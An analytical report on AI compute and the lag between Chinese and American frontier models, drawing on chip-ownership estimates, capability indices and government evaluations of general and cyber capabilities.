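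Human researchers would still help as long as they did something better than AI. But the more research AI can do, the less a lab gains from extra researchers and the more it gains from extra chips. This would put Chinese developers at a disadvantage, because they can find good researchers more easily than they can get Nvidia's best processors. They could buy some AI labour from abroad, which would run on someone else's chips, but Anthropic, for one, does not offer Claude in China.

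OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this figure, think that running AI models probably still accounts for a small share of research spending. But running them now takes up chips that could be used for experiments.

Better software could relieve the shortage, and some researchers think it could do so fast enough for AI progress to accelerate without new chips or people. Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets done per unit of compute. If AI learns to do more tasks but does not become more efficient, the lab only spreads the same chips across more tasks.

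Tadepalli expresses improvements in capability and efficiency as returns on research effort, and both returns must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating. His central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against treating this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. If he is right, a lab that is short of chips should care more about reducing the compute its AI researchers need to run than about teaching them new tasks. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so his results don't establish whether a shortage of that compute would stop the acceleration.

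Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain itself. They measure capability on an index from Epoch AI and calculate that one extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made researchers four times as productive over that time, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, the gain per point would be:

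4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but that the gain per point is rising. Their threshold depends on several uncertain estimates, so AI labour could cross it earlier or later than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests.

AI researchers might also find ways to need less compute for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions better predictions from small experiments, software that reduces the compute each experiment needs, and improvements that need no experiments at all. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run were as informative as a full one, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful experiments. A lab with few chips might then be able to test every worthwhile idea, and a rival with more chips would gain little from running more experiments. But as long as both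 labs have more good ideas than they can test, a rival with 20 times the compute can still test 20 times as many.

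## How far developers without free chip access trail the leaders

The largest American developers may have dozens of times as many chips as a Chinese start-up like DeepSeek, yet in most tests the best Chinese models trail theirs by only four to eight months. Both gaps are hard to measure, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they use and outsiders can test only the models they can access.

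### Who has the chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. These figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents and a Chinese total of a little over 1 million.

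Epoch AI starts from chipmakers' sales and divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip into H100 equivalents by its peak speed with 8-bit numbers. This ignores differences in software, so it probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are. But the Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

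Many developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, mostly from their electricity capacity and spending:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
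| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Epoch AI's figures support this if smuggled chips are counted. Adding its central estimate of 660,000 diverted chips to the roughly one million that Chinese companies bought openly gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what OpenAI has. But the number of diverted chips is very uncertain, so China could have had between 1.3 million and 2.6 million. Counting rented capacity as well would probably put China ahead of OpenAI.

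The comparison may still be roughly right at the end of 2026. The Institute for Progress expected China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by then, including rented ones. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. If its computing power also triples, it will have 5.2 million H100-equivalents.

No single Chinese developer has close to the national total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far, so the best figure for a single Chinese lab is the 20,000 "H-equivalents" that Liang reportedly gave for DeepSeek. If that is correct, OpenAI had 87 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as DeepSeek had in May 2026.

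### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It put the average lag of open models at three months in October 2025 and at four months, or eight points on the index, for January to May 2026. The best open models of 2026 have been Chinese, so this is now almost a comparison between China and the United States. In earlier years the open models also included American ones such as Meta's Llama, which may be why their average lag was shorter than that of Chinese models.

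In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that these averages depend heavily on how a lag is defined. New models come out every few weeks or months and rarely have identical scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. But GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 beat by less than two points, was already more than eight months old. Five months and more than eight months are both defensible measures of Moonshot's lag. Instead of comparing individual models, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each group's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

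The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses trend lines of this kind. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. It tested the model in April on nine sets of tasks in five fields, from mathematics to cybersecurity. It then used a statistical method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

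chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

By this measure, V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5. The newest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results were much better, putting V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, so the company probably did not misreport its results. The two evaluations differ because they used different tests. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics contests, but all the models did well on these, so the results could hardly show a gap. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but they can't tune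 it to a test they have never seen.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has some reason to find that American models are ahead. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and two months later it confirmed progress by a Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performs about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between two Claude models from spring 2026, but on PortBench the model did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

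Free access to chips does not guarantee a smaller lag. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, four points below DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January.

### The lag in cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, reports results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

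The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. The institute concluded that the two Chinese models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range slightly understates V4 Pro's lag, because in the network attack it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been at the frontier.

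The result also gives little information about the lag behind the newest American models, because testers can measure a lag only after the follower catches up. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded. In July, nobody could tell how long Chinese developers would need to match those gains.

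Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that month and did not match them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect what those models can do, which is more than ordinary customers can get from them.

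### Did the gap widen in 2026?

At the January 2026 Beijing conference where Justin Lin described Alibaba's lack of compute, Zhipu (Z.ai) founder Tang Jie said, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening," according to Mint. The same article cites Epoch AI's finding that DeepSeek and Alibaba had cut the gap to as little as four months.

Tang gave no figures in the remarks that Mint quotes, and he may have had chips or unreleased models in mind. His company had listed its shares in Hong Kong that month, so he had an obvious reason to sound optimistic, which makes the remark more credible. The measured lags do not show a steady trend in either direction:

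| Tester and period | Models trailing | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese | General | 7 (4–14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open | General | 4 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Open | Cyber | 6–10 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
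| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Until July, testers who repeated their own measurements mostly found that the gap had shrunk. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is based on different cyber tests from the British figure, so it is only weak evidence that the gap grew again.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index suggests a much bigger change. Most of its tests involve practical work, and it compares models that customers can use. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the scores for April, Artificial Analysis (2026) those for June and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* those for July. Tom's Hardware reports the November scores:

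| 2026 | Best American model | Best open Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | 6 |
| June (revised index) | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 44 | 16 |
| July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| November (revised again) | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

Much of this movement comes from changes to the index. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in June, GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 and Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43. The gap between them doubled from 6 points to 12, although neither model had changed. The new tests may have measured an existing difference more accurately. Then a single release, Kimi K3, reduced the gap between the leaders to three points.

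The gap seems to have widened in November because of both the latest revision and American progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 10 points less than its predecessor had in July. It is unlikely to be a worse model, so the revision probably took at least 10 points off its score. If American models again lost about half as much, Fable 5 would have fallen to 55. The revision would then account for 5 of the 15 points by which the gap grew, and American progress since July for the other 10. This split is rough because it assumes that the two revisions had similar effects and that Moonshot made no progress.

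The new US rule on rented chips cannot explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, because Moonshot launched the model in October and the rule took effect on 19 November. Tom's Hardware writes that chip restrictions and safeguards against distillation could widen the lag of Chinese models to up to nine months, from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated for open models in September. Nobody has measured a nine-month lag yet. Tom's Hardware also cites a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models as if it applied to intelligence in general, but Epoch AI measured it only for cybersecurity.

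### What a lag in months leaves out

Two developers with equally good models can differ greatly in how many people they can serve. OpenAI has around a billion users and spent about half of its compute on inference in 2025. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of that difference comes from low Chinese prices. UK AISI found that, at advertised rates, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's low price is hard to explain if the company is badly short of inference chips, and it fits Liang's statement that compute was not limiting DeepSeek's income from businesses.

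Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of speed. *On Kimi K3*, a blog post written around the model's release, notes that all of Moonshot's published results used the maximum effort setting, which typically takes many more tokens than the American models needed in similar tests. Users would have to wait for those tokens, and Moonshot needs chips to produce them.

The lag between finished models doesn't measure research capacity either. OpenAI used the other half of its compute, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

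Unreleased models could make the true gap larger. Epoch AI's data include a mathematics system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 without releasing it, and the system has no score on the index. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but a lab that gives its models away has less reason to withhold a finished one.

*On Kimi K3* guesses that the model was six months behind the best closed models, and at least four months behind. That lag is shorter than in the past, but according to the paper, the leaders now improve more in six months than they used to.

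### Why the lag is shorter than the chip gap suggests

If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, the lag formula says OpenAI's 87-fold advantage in chips would put DeepSeek 20 months behind. Liang's estimates reportedly ranged from six months to two years. Most measured lags are between four and eight months, so either something is compensating for the missing chips or the tests don't capture the whole gap.

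One reason is that the leaders put only a small part of their chips into any one model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek's V3.1, released two weeks later, took 3.6 × 10²⁴. The ratio of training compute is therefore 18, far less than the ratio of chips, which is 87. It is close to the one-twentieth that Liang mentioned, so he was probably talking about training runs. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the true compute ratio would have to be almost five times larger to match the ratio of chips.

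Even an 18-fold ratio would give a lag of about 13 months with the same growth rates. Chinese models matched GPT-5 after about eight, according to both CAISI's tests of V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6's score on Epoch AI's index. To make up an 18-fold difference in that time, compute and efficiency together have to improve about 60-fold a year:

(growth in compute × gain in efficiency)^0.7 ≈ 18

Chinese training runs seem to have grown much more slowly than fivefold a year. DeepSeek's R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ a year later, an increase of less than half. With growth this slow, efficiency would have to improve about 40-fold a year, instead of the 12-fold that would be enough with fivefold growth. That is much faster than most estimates for pre-training, but within the 16-fold to 60-fold range that Scher found for developers catching up with existing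 models.

Good methods explain some of this gain. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, took about as much training compute as an Alibaba model released a week or two earlier, but scored five points lower on Epoch AI's index. The margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best ideas into a model it gave away. Still, the result does not support Liang's belief in 2024 that Chinese developers need four times as much compute for the same quality. Moonshot reports that one feature of Kimi K3's design cut the training compute needed to match a standard model by 20 per cent. A lab would need many such improvements every year to approach a 40-fold gain.

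Distillation probably explains another part. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 came so close to the leaders on general tests but did so badly at hacking. American developers block many of their models' answers about how to attack software, so a model trained on the remaining answers would be weakest there. GLM-5.2 does not fit this pattern, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. Without access to the developers' training data, outsiders cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of better methods.

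The measured lag is short partly because of the tests used. V4 Pro trailed by two months on tests its developer chose and by eight months in CAISI's evaluation. CAISI's private tests reduce this problem, but on half of the tests in that evaluation, V4 Pro scored at least 90 per cent or came within a few points of the best American result.

Liang's longer estimates may therefore reflect a lag in pre-training that most tests miss. *On Kimi K3* judged that Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, the stage that needs the most chips. If Liang meant how long DeepSeek would take to build a model as large as the biggest American ones, a lag of one to two years is compatible with test results that put V4 Pro only eight months behind.
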